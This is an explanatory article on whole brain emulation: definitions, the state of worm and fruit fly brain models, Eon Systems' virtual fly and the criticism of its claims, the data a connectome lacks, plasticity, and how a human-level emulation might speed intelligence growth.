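# Whole brain emulation: when it might reach human level, and how that would change the pace of intelligence growth

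## What is a whole brain emulation?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Science fiction usually calls this uploading. Rough models exist today for the nervous systems of a worm, a larval fish and a fruit fly, but Schons judged in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (October 2025) that no brain model was yet fully accurate biologically. Emulating a human brain would be a much larger project. It could also change the pace of intelligence growth, because a human emulation could reason, hold a job and do research, and its owners could copy it and perhaps run it faster than a living brain.

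### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A brain works largely through neurons, cells that pass signals to one another. A neuron collects signals along branching fibres. When enough signals arrive close together, the voltage across the cell's outer membrane jumps and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. This pulse, called a spike, travels down a longer fibre towards other neurons. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire its own spike.

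Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes both their strengths and the wiring between neurons. The brain learns through these changes, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, alter how whole groups of neurons respond. A connectome is a complete map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses.

Researchers start with small brains. The figures below come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), the web edition of a survey with contributions from more than 45 experts.

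| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 6,200 | 0.002 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 0.04 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per mm³ | 420–460 |
| Human | about 86 billion | no total given | 1–1.5 million |

The number of neurons grows about 500-fold from worm to fly, 500-fold again from fly to mouse, and 1,200-fold from mouse to human, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a short summary of the same survey. The task of emulation grows faster than the number of neurons. A microscope has to image the brain's whole volume, and a mouse brain has roughly 10,000 times the volume of a fly's. The number of synapses per neuron also rises, from about 20 in the worm to 360 in the fly and 3,000 in the mouse, based on figures in the summary's table.

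### Emulation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) supplied much of the field's framework. It built on discussions at a two-day workshop in May 2007, where the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, brought together specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. The resulting roadmap defines terms, lists the capabilities that builders would need and sets out a series of milestones from worm to human. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, still take their definition of emulation from it, and Zanichelli and colleagues present their survey as a reassessment of progress since 2008.

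Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets a modern machine run programs written for an old one by imitating the old machine's internal operations. An emulation matches a system's outputs by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the earlier text of the survey, gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can produce entries in the writer's style, and more text will bring it closer. It is still a simulation, because nothing inside it corresponds to the neurons that produced the original entries. This matters when the diarist meets a situation the diary never covered. A model fitted to past outputs may guess well or badly, whereas a model with the right internal workings should respond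 and go on learning as the person would.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a strict version of the distinction. Suppose a system has an internal state x, which changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, and a further rule g that turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own rules F and G simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It also emulates the system if F is the same as the system's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

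No model of a brain is likely to meet this standard. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between a model and the original grow until the two no longer behave alike. But people think coherently even though their brains are noisy. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that passes this test behaves in a way the original could have, though not necessarily as it actually did.

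That leaves open which internal workings a model has to include. The roadmap sets out eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll most of the workshop's participants expected the answer to lie at levels four to six. Level four is a network of spiking neurons, level five adds the electrical behaviour of each neuron's separate parts, and level six adds the concentrations of chemicals inside them. (The choice has a very large effect on how much computing an emulation needs.)

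All these estimates assume what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level the finer details stop affecting the larger behaviour, or affect it only in ways that a simple rule can summarise. Computers have this property, since one can predict what a program will do from its logic operations without following the currents in the chip, but turbulent fluids do not. Nobody has shown which case the brain resembles, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no suitable level exists. The physicist Richard Jones, whose objection appears in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online guide to Bostrom's later book, argues that the project is hopeless because a model would have to go down to molecules.

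### What counts as success

Zanichelli and colleagues set a floor for calling something a brain emulation at all. A "minimal brain emulation" must

- include approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- treat each neuron as at least a point neuron, that is, as a single electrical unit;
- run at the time scale on which neurons spike.

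The current threshold for "whole brain" is 95 per cent of the animal's neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. It comes from the web edition, which Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repository*, date to 2026. The 2025 text set the threshold at 90 per cent of the neurons.

The survey describes these conditions as necessary but not sufficient. A model could contain every neuron, correctly wired, but have synapse strengths so far off that it behaves unlike any real animal. The list also omits plasticity, so a model could meet every condition without being able to learn anything.

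Schons uses a stricter standard in his own guide, which he calls biologically faithful emulation. It adds the growth and pruning of connections, compartment models (in which each neuron consists of several interacting parts), non-neuronal cells, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes a behavioural test for worm models. The model should react as the real worm would when it is poked or exposed to light, and it should keep acting like a worm over time instead of accumulating errors. A convincing emulation would have to meet both kinds of requirement, because a good simulation could also pass the behavioural test, and including the right parts does not show that they work.

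The roadmap describes several further grades of success for emulating a human brain. An emulation might show the full range of human behaviour and learning without resembling anyone in particular, retain most of the original person's memories and skills, or do every task in some human job. Sandberg and Bostrom also list being conscious and being the same person as the original, but leave both aside as philosophical questions.

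The effect on intelligence growth depends on what work an emulation can do. Here, a human-level emulation means an emulation of a human brain that can do the intellectual work its original could do, including learning. It might reach that level even with an altered personality or patchy memories. Bostrom allows for such lower-fidelity results, including systems that can do some human tasks but are alien in other respects.

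### Scanning, translation and running the model

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work of building an emulation into three tasks. The first is scanning, in which technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into pieces small enough for a microscope, and image every piece in enough detail to show the synapses and the thinnest fibres. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that this destroys the brain, because scanning a living one in such detail looks much harder.

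Translation turns the images into the parameters and rules of a working model. Software has to correct distortions, trace each neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses and identify the type of every cell. It then has to estimate quantities that the images may not show directly, such as how strongly a synapse acts on the next neuron.

The last task is to run the model, on a computer with enough memory to hold it, enough processing power to update it and fast enough links between processors. The emulation also needs a simulated body and surroundings, or a robot, since a brain without inputs and outputs has nothing to respond to. (The roadmap's own name for this task is "simulation", a different use of the word from the one above.)

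*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares scanning a brain to reading out the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers that store what the network has learned. Weights are useless without the program that uses them, and scientists still have to discover the brain's equivalent of that program, so a connectome is not yet an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore list recording living brains as a core capability, alongside mapping and modelling. If researchers can record an animal's neurons at work and then map the same animal's wiring, they can learn how structure gives rise to activity and try to apply the rule to brains too large to record in full.

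### Growth before and after human level

Nick Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), whose fourth chapter asks how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to something radically beyond it. He calls this passage the takeoff, and he describes it with a schematic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. It can come from human engineers or, later, from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve at a given stage. Intelligence grows twice as fast if optimisation power doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, but the growth rate doesn't change if both double.

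*Superintelligence 6*, the reading guide to that chapter, calls the equation true by definition, which seems the right way to read it. Bostrom gives no unit for intelligence, so nobody can put numbers into the equation as it stands. It is useful mainly for sorting arguments, because anyone who predicts a fast takeoff has to say whether effort will rise or recalcitrance will fall, and why.

The periods before and after the first human-level emulation need separate treatment. Before it, progress consists of better microscopes, tracing software and neuroscience, and cheaper computing. These advances may not show up as machine intelligence, because a partial emulation does not have a proportional share of a person's intelligence. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares this to breaking into a locked store of somebody else's technology, where better lock-picking tools yield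 nothing until the door opens and a great deal becomes available at once.

After that, the pace depends on how easily people, and the emulations themselves, can improve a mind that already exists as software. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He thinks improvement would probably get easier once a human-level emulation is running, then harder again as the easier improvements run out. We can't infer much about the speed of a takeoff from an estimated arrival date. An emulation might not arrive until 2100 and still lead to a takeoff lasting only a few months, while one that arrived early could be very hard to improve.

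"Intelligence" in the equation also covers several kinds of gain, which Bostrom separates in the previous chapter. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives Bostrom's definition of the simplest kind, a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. An emulation running at twelve times human speed would do a year's thinking in a month. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, defines a second kind as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A company might make a thousand copies of one scanned brain and set each to a different part of a problem. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines a third kind as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better.

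Running one emulation at a thousand times human speed takes roughly as much computing as running a thousand copies at normal speed, but the two suit different work. A single fast emulation is better for a long proof in which every step depends on the one before, while copies are better for checking a thousand unrelated proofs. Neither will help much with a problem that the person whose brain was scanned couldn't solve however long they thought about it.

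Running an emulation faster or making more copies of it requires more or faster hardware, but no theory of how the mind works. The roadmap's premise is that building an emulation does not require such a theory either, only a complete inventory of a brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. A team that succeeded this way would have a working mind but would not know how to make a better one. It would be unusually well placed to find out, since it could alter a copy, test the result, and go back to the original if the change did harm.

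## How well do worm and fruit fly models work?

### The worm

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, was the first animal to have its connectome mapped. White and colleagues published the map in 1986 after about fifteen years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand. Forty years later, nobody has built a model that reproduces the full range of the worm's behaviour.

One reason is that the wiring diagram leaves out much of what a model needs. The 1986 map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions (points where current passes directly from one neuron to another), but not how strongly they act or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers can measure these properties by holding a fine electrode against a single cell. In a worm, they have to cut through a tough outer layer and keep the animal still, and they can record only one or a few cells at a time.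 According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, such recordings exist for only a small share of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage. Modellers fill in the rest with values from related channels in other species.

The worm's neurons also send many of their signals outside the wiring. They release neuropeptides, small molecules that can act on neurons with no synapse from the cell that released them. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often didn't flow as expected from the wiring. As of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no worm model included neuropeptides.

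Recordings from living worms could supply some of the missing information. But a worm's nervous system bends as the worm crawls, which makes single neurons hard to follow. Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 head neurons in about 60 moving worms, for 16 minutes each and at fewer than two images a second. Pooling data from many animals is also difficult, because as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

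Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the underlying biology. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms by their estimate, and the result would still be only a simulation.

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, aims to simulate the whole worm, from ion channels up to muscles. Its virtual worm can crawl, but in the version that the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes, information flows only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to its surroundings.

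BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the missing feedback. Its 136 neurons, each divided into many small compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel, drive a soft virtual body with 96 muscles. As the body moves, the smells around it change, which alters the input to the neurons. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as real worms do. When Zhao and colleagues removed the synapses or gap junctions, activity across the network broke down and the worm had trouble moving forward.

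The worm model by Zhao and colleagues rests on less biological data than its detail suggests. They checked their single-neuron models against electrode recordings for five neurons, and assigned settings to the others according to those neurons' function. They then used software to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the resemblance partly results from this tuning.

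BAAIWorm also leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and nearly all of its behaviour, including learning. Real worms learn to approach smells they have encountered with food and to avoid those they have encountered with harm. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes no plasticity in BAAIWorm.

### Two maps of the fly

Fly modellers have done nearly the opposite, simulating almost the whole brain with very simple neurons. They could do this because of FlyWire, the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, which Dorkenwald and colleagues published in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024). It contains 139,255 neurons, all from one seven-day-old female. Software traced the neurons through thousands of microscope images, and hundreds of researchers and volunteers corrected its mistakes. Machine learning then predicted from the images which neurotransmitter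 (the chemical that carries a signal across a synapse) each neuron uses.

The FlyWire map covers a fly's brain but not its ventral nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings and does roughly the job of a spinal cord. Descending neurons carry commands from the brain to this cord, so FlyWire contains only part of each of them.

A second map, published in *Cell* in September 2026, fills this gap. It is the complete connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons, including about 33,000 in the nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, credit it to the Janelia research campus in the United States, Google and their partners. Modellers can now follow the wiring of a single animal from its brain to the motor neurons of its legs, but the map does not include the muscles.

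### Turning wiring into a model

The best-tested model of the whole fly brain predates the male map. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built it from an earlier version of FlyWire with 127,400 usable neurons (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024). The visual areas in that version were only about 80 per cent complete, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, and most of the missing neurons were light receptors in the eye.

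Every neuron in the model follows the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts. Incoming spikes push the voltage up or down, and it then leaks back towards the resting value. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, drops back to −52 and ignores all input for 2.2 milliseconds. For a neuron with voltage v and total synaptic input g, the equations are:

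dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) ÷ T and dg/dt = −g ÷ τ

Here T is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly the voltage leaks away, while τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the input fades. Whenever a neuron further up the line fires, g jumps by a weight w:

w = number of synapses between the two neurons × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

The number of synapses comes from the map. The sign depends on the predicted neurotransmitter, with neurons that use acetylcholine exciting their targets (+1) and those that use GABA or glutamate inhibiting them (−1). About 7 per cent of the fly's neurons use dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which often work as neuromodulators, but the model treats them as simple excitation.

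Given these numbers, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so a neuron usually needs many inputs close together.

Shiu and colleagues did not train their model on anything, and they took every setting but one from earlier work on flies. The exception is the effect of a single synapse, which they set to 0.275 millivolts throughout the brain because that value gave a realistic response in the fly's feeding circuit.

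### From sugar to the proboscis

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. It starts by lifting the first segment, which a motor neuron called MN9 controls. *Motor control of Drosophila feeding behavior* notes that the taste neurons don't connect directly to MN9, so the signal has to pass through other neurons. The whole route is inside the brain, which makes it a good test for a model of the brain alone.

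Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the model's head. When these neurons fired at 10 spikes a second, 45 neurons in the whole brain responded, and at 200 spikes a second the number rose to 455. The proboscis motor neuron MN9 fired more as the sugar signal grew, and it fired more strongly on the side opposite the sugar. That fits the behaviour of live flies, which bend the proboscis towards the side where they taste food.

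MN9's response to sugar is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had set the strength of a synapse to produce it. They therefore ran a control with randomly shuffled connection weights. MN9 responded in every run with the real weights but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones, so the tuning alone can't explain the result.

It is harder to predict which neurons carry the signal between the sugar input and MN9. The team took the 200 neurons that responded most to sugar and activated each one separately. They then repeated the sugar test 200 times, silencing a different neuron each time. In the model, 47 neurons responded to sugar and could also make MN9 fire without it. For 14 of these, silencing the neuron cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth at one or more levels of sugar input.

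Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron involved in this behaviour. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight of them can activate MN9. It was less accurate about which types are necessary for the behaviour, identifying three of the five that experiments had found.

### Tests in live flies

The team also screened a large set of neurons near the feeding circuit. They bred flies in which light would switch on one chosen type of neuron, and checked whether the proboscis lifted. Of 106 types, the model predicted that 11 would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

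The model got 101 of 106 predictions right, or 95 per cent, but that figure overstates how well it works. Only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis, so always predicting no movement would have scored 87 per cent. The model's more impressive result is that it found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm.

Shiu and colleagues could test 164 predictions across all their experiments, and 91 per cent were correct. Excluding the screen, 84 per cent were correct, which is probably the fairer measure.

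Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to salt. The model correctly predicted that these neurons would hold the proboscis back when the fly tasted weak sugar, but would not stop it from responding to strong sugar.

The researchers found something similar in the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same neuron in that circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate that neuron, and recordings from live flies matched the prediction. Someone reading the map might expect both groups to activate it, but in the model, other neurons inhibit it whenever the group with 78 synapses fires.

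The model can't reproduce the effect of a neuron called Phantom, which sets off feeding in a live fly, perhaps by inhibiting another neuron that normally holds feeding back. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also misjudged a neuron called Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides.

The model's results also depend on an assumption about glutamate, which can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. When the researchers treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the screen rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

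These tests cover feeding and antennal grooming, both of which start from a clear stimulus and end in a simple movement. Nobody has tested the model this way across the rest of a fly's behaviour. Shiu and colleagues don't trust its absolute firing rates, so they rely on comparisons between conditions. Still, the result is striking for such a crude model, because wiring and predicted neurotransmitters were enough to work out much of how two circuits function, including things nobody had known.

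### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, and then eats. According to ForkLog, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the world's "first embodiment of a full brain emulation" to produce several kinds of behaviour. A day after releasing the video, the company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly.

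Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a much more modest technical account. It describes the project as combining models that other groups had mostly built already. The brain is the model from the 2024 paper, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds the software passes signals from the virtual world to the brain's sensory neurons, reads the activity of a few output neurons, and moves the body accordingly.

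The measured wiring is the middle of this loop. When the fly touches food, activity spreads from its taste neurons to MN9 along connections from the FlyWire map. When dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, that activity spreads along mapped connections to the descending neurons that trigger grooming. Shiu and colleagues had already shown both results in a brain model without a body.

Eon's engineers had to supply most of the connection between the brain model and the body. They decided by hand how strongly each stimulus should excite the sensory neurons, and how far the fly should turn when a steering neuron fires. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but the demonstration uses only a handful. Walking is produced by controllers trained to imitate real flies. The simulated fly also has a separate, published model of the visual system, but Eon calls its activity "decorative"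 because it has little effect on what the fly does.

So the wiring influences when the fly grooms, eats or turns, but it doesn't determine how the legs move. Eon Systems reasonably compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without modelling the engine. Viewers can therefore learn very little about the brain model from the walking, which is the most lifelike part of the video.

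Critics objected mainly to Eon's claims. According to the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, The Verge pointed out that Eon had offered no description of its methods, no scientific paper and no independent check. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had released code for the brain model, which was already public science, but not for the new part, the model's link to the body. Troitsky Variant reports that there was still no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system by mid-October 2026.

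Kenneth Hayworth, a fly researcher who has long argued for preserving human brains so that they can be uploaded later, called the video misleading. He thinks that the field still lacks data on the electrical and molecular behaviour of each type of neuron and synapse, and that collecting it could take decades.

According to announcement text on Human Progress, the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, but Shiu and colleagues report 91 per cent overall. The higher figure may come from the screen of 106 neuron types.

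Eon Systems concedes much of this in its technical account. It warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can recover an animal's full behaviour, and lists learning, hunger and hormones among the features largely missing. Those caveats are hard to reconcile with the announcement that a fly had been uploaded. The demonstration is useful for testing ways to connect a brain model to a body, but it adds little to the 2024 paper's evidence about the brain itself.

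### What lifelike behaviour proves

A few weeks after the video, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington published a preprint about what they called a digital sphinx. According to Troitsky Variant, they turned the worm's connectome into a neural network and used it to drive the same virtual fly body through a small network they had trained to reproduce a real fly's gait. The sphinx walked well, with realistic joint movements and all six legs coordinated, even though a worm has no legs and its entire nervous system has fewer neurons than a fly uses to control its leg muscles.

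Eon's fly has a better claim to realism, because it at least connects a fly's brain to a fly's body through neurons with known roles. But the sphinx shows that a trained link can produce convincing movement whatever is connected to it. Realistic movement doesn't even require a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

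Within days of the male map's announcement in September 2026, hobbyists were training its connectome to play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Others have run a fly connectome in Minecraft. Flies didn't evolve to play video games, so any skill must come largely from the training and from how the programmers connected the game to the neurons. A shuffled connectome might learn to play just as well. Unless someone compares the two, as Shiu and colleagues did for feeding, we can't tell from the score whether the model works like a fly's brain.

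### How close the models are to an emulation

The table compares BAAIWorm and the 2024 fly model with the five conditions for a minimal brain emulation.

| Condition | BAAIWorm | Shiu and colleagues' fly model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95 per cent of neurons | No: 136 of about 300 | Just short: 127,400 of 139,255, or 91 per cent |
| Accurate connectome | Partly: real wiring, but software tuned the synapses | Mostly: real synapse counts, but no gap junctions |
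| Diverse cell types | Partly: settings vary by functional group | No: neurons differ only in their wiring and sign |
| At least point neurons | Yes: many compartments per neuron | Yes |
| Time scale of spikes | Yes | Yes, though firing rates are unreliable |

The fly model would have met the 2025 threshold for neuron count, which was 90 per cent. The finished FlyWire map should close the remaining gap, and Eon Systems already reports about 140,000 neurons for the brain in its demonstration. Cell types are a harder problem. FlyWire labels them, but nobody has measured each type's electrical properties, so every neuron in the model behaves identically.

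Lappalainen and colleagues found a partial way around this in 2024, in the model that supplies the vision for Eon's fly. It covers about 45,000 neurons of 64 types in the visual system. They kept the measured wiring fixed and trained the network to detect motion in film clips, which set the time constant, resting voltage and synapse strengths for each cell type. The resulting activity matched recordings not used in training and agreed with some 25 independent studies, as Troitsky Variant notes. However, the model's neurons don't spike, and it isn't clear what task could play the same role for the rest of the brain.

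Newer work is extending the models from the brain towards the body. Eon Systems points to a 2025 preprint in which Pugliese and colleagues use a computer model to predict what particular descending neurons do. Eon also suggests extending its own brain model into the nerve cord, and the male map now provides the wiring for that. The fly's own circuits could then do some of what the trained walking controllers do now. The simulated fly would still have no memory, because the weights in the brain model never change, whereas a live fly can remember a rejected courtship or the outcome of a fight.

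## What does success with an insect show about a human brain?

Nobody has yet built a working emulation of an insect. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation, reported in May 2026 that scientists think full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a working insect emulation would allow a decent guess at how hard it will be to emulate a human, and that a mouse emulation would allow a precise one.

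A team that emulated a fly's brain would plausibly have solved part of the problem of emulating a human's, because the two are made of similar parts. Flies, mice and people all have neurons that fire spikes, synapses that release many of the same chemicals, and ion channels that work in much the same way. But a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and it spends decades learning things no fly could learn.

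Success with a fly should teach researchers which biological details a model can leave out, and how to work out what a neuron does from its shape, wiring and molecules. Both lessons should carry over to a larger brain. Success would reveal much less about how to handle a brain's size, the long and intricate neurons of mammals, or years of learning. And because flies can't think like people, a fly emulation can't prove that a human emulation would.

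### What a wiring map leaves out

A programmer who has a connectome still needs to know how strongly each synapse acts, how long its effect lasts, and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. The programmer also needs each neuron's firing threshold, recovery time and level of background activity, and, for a compartment model, the mix of ion channels in each part of the neuron. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all the existing connectomes, show shapes well but reveal little about the receptors and channels that determine these values.

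Shiu and colleagues avoided most of this by giving every neuron in their fly model the same properties, which was good enough for feeding and grooming.

The obvious way to find the missing numbers is to record neurons in a living brain and adjust the model until its activity matches. Unfortunately, many different settings can produce the same activity. Suppose neuron S connects to both A and B, and A also connects to B. In a simple model, B's firing rate depends on the strengths of its two inputs, w and u:

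B = w × A + u × S

If A always fires at the same rate as S, we can learn only the sum of w and u from a recording. When all three neurons fire at 10 spikes a second, the sum must be 1, but B might be getting all its input from A, all of it from S, or any mixture. More recording won't separate w from u if A and S keep firing at the same rate.

An experimenter can find w and u by making A fire while S is silent. If A fires at 10 spikes a second and B responds at 2, then w is 0.2 and u must be 0.8. Neuroscientists often do this with optogenetics, genetically altering neurons so that light switches them on or off. Real circuits have far more unknowns and don't add up their inputs so neatly, but they pose the same problem.

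One of the most detailed models of mouse cortex matched the recordings used to tune it but failed to match a different kind of measurement. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute modelled a patch of visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons, adjusting the connections until the neurons' firing matched recordings from live mice. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Rimehaug and colleagues later compared the model with the pattern of electrical currents at different depths in the cortex and found that it didn't fit. They had to change connection strengths and add feedback connections to improve the match.

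Testing every connection by perturbation soon becomes impractical. A fly's 140,000 neurons form almost 20 billion pairs, counting each direction separately. In 2024 Pospisil and colleagues suggested using the connectome to choose which pairs to test. Only about 0.01 per cent of the pairs share a synapse, which leaves roughly 2 million. This approach relies on the assumption that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other. That may be wrong, since Randi and colleagues found many signals in the worm that travelled outside the wiring, and flies also use neuropeptides.

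Perturbations can also help to train a model. Cowley and colleagues filmed 459 pairs of courting flies, silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in the males. Each time, they switched off the matching unit in an artificial network, so that the network had to learn what that type contributes to behaviour. They trained the network on behaviour alone, without any neural data. The activity of its units still showed a 35 per cent correlation with recordings from live flies, which is modest but impressive given that training.

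Researchers can't record or perturb most of a mammal's brain, so they will have to infer much of what its neurons do from their structure. Some evidence suggests this can work. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the tissue under an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger, so a good scan may reveal much more about synaptic strength than a count of synapses does.

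The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* proposes learning such rules in small animals first, from recordings, perturbations, wiring and molecular data that all come from the same animal. Researchers could then check whether a fly's rules apply to people, because surgeons sometimes remove living brain tissue from patients, and slices of it show how human neurons and synapses behave.

### From milliseconds to days

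A model whose parameters were all correct at the moment of the scan would still go wrong if its synapses couldn't change. Changes in a brain happen over very different timescales, and the slower ones are harder to model.

| Timescale | What changes | Usual way of modelling it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages, spikes and the response at each synapse | Equations for the cell's voltage or its ion channels |
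| Milliseconds to seconds | Synapses weaken or strengthen with repeated use | A supply of transmitter that runs down and refills |
| Minutes to days | Synapses become stronger or weaker for much longer | Rules based on the timing of spikes or on calcium |
| Days or longer | Neurons grow new connections and lose old ones | Most models leave it out |

The fastest changes are the best understood. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out equations for the spike in 1952 from experiments on squid, and modellers still use them. Short-term changes at synapses are also fairly easy to model. In one common model, each spike uses up a fixed share of the synapse's available transmitter, and the supply then gradually recovers. If the share is a half, a second spike straight after the first has only half the effect. This model fits laboratory data well, and researchers can check it with electrodes in a short experiment.

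Long-term plasticity, which probably underlies most learning and memory, is much harder. A popular rule depends on which of two connected neurons fires first. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse gets stronger, and if it fires shortly after, the synapse gets weaker. For a gap of Δt between the two spikes, the change in strength is:

Δw = +A × e^(−Δt/τ) if the sender fires first, or −B × e^(−Δt/τ) if it fires second

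A and B set the size of the change, and τ, typically tens of milliseconds, sets how close together the spikes must be. The basic rule fails when neurons fire in bursts or at high rates, so newer versions account for several spikes at once or track the calcium flowing into the cell. These versions reproduce what happens under particular laboratory conditions, but it isn't clear that they would work in an animal going about its normal life.

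Lasting changes also depend on chemistry that these rules leave out. A larval zebrafish that is startled repeatedly gradually stops trying to escape, but it can't retain this habit for long unless its cells make new proteins. A model consisting only of voltages and synaptic weights leaves out those proteins. A patient on certain sedatives can hold a conversation and remember none of it the next day, so a brain can think more or less normally while its learning is badly impaired, and an emulation might have the same problem.

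Brain scans alone can't supply the missing rules for how synapses change. Mapping every synapse destroys the brain, so researchers can't scan it before and after an experience to see how each synapse's strength changed. Comparing a trained animal with an untrained one helps only a little, because their wiring would have differed anyway. Researchers can use microscopes to observe some synapses repeatedly in living tissue, but no method can follow all of a brain's synapses for days along with the molecules that control them.

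The value of emulating an insect therefore depends heavily on whether the emulation can learn. Live flies can learn, so researchers could test whether a virtual fly does too. A virtual fly that fed, groomed and walked perfectly but never learned would settle questions about fast signalling, but not the harder questions about learning.

### Recording a whole fish brain

The larval zebrafish is the best animal for studying activity across a whole brain. A few days after hatching, it has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so researchers can see almost all of them with a microscope. They give the neurons a protein that glows when calcium rises, which happens after a spike.

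ZAPBench, a dataset that Lueckmann and colleagues released in 2025, contains two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish. The fish's head was held still while it responded to nine kinds of visual scene, such as moving stripes and sudden darkness. ZAPBench is also a benchmark in which a model uses 10 seconds of activity to predict the next 30. The model's score is the average difference between the predicted and actual activity of each neuron.

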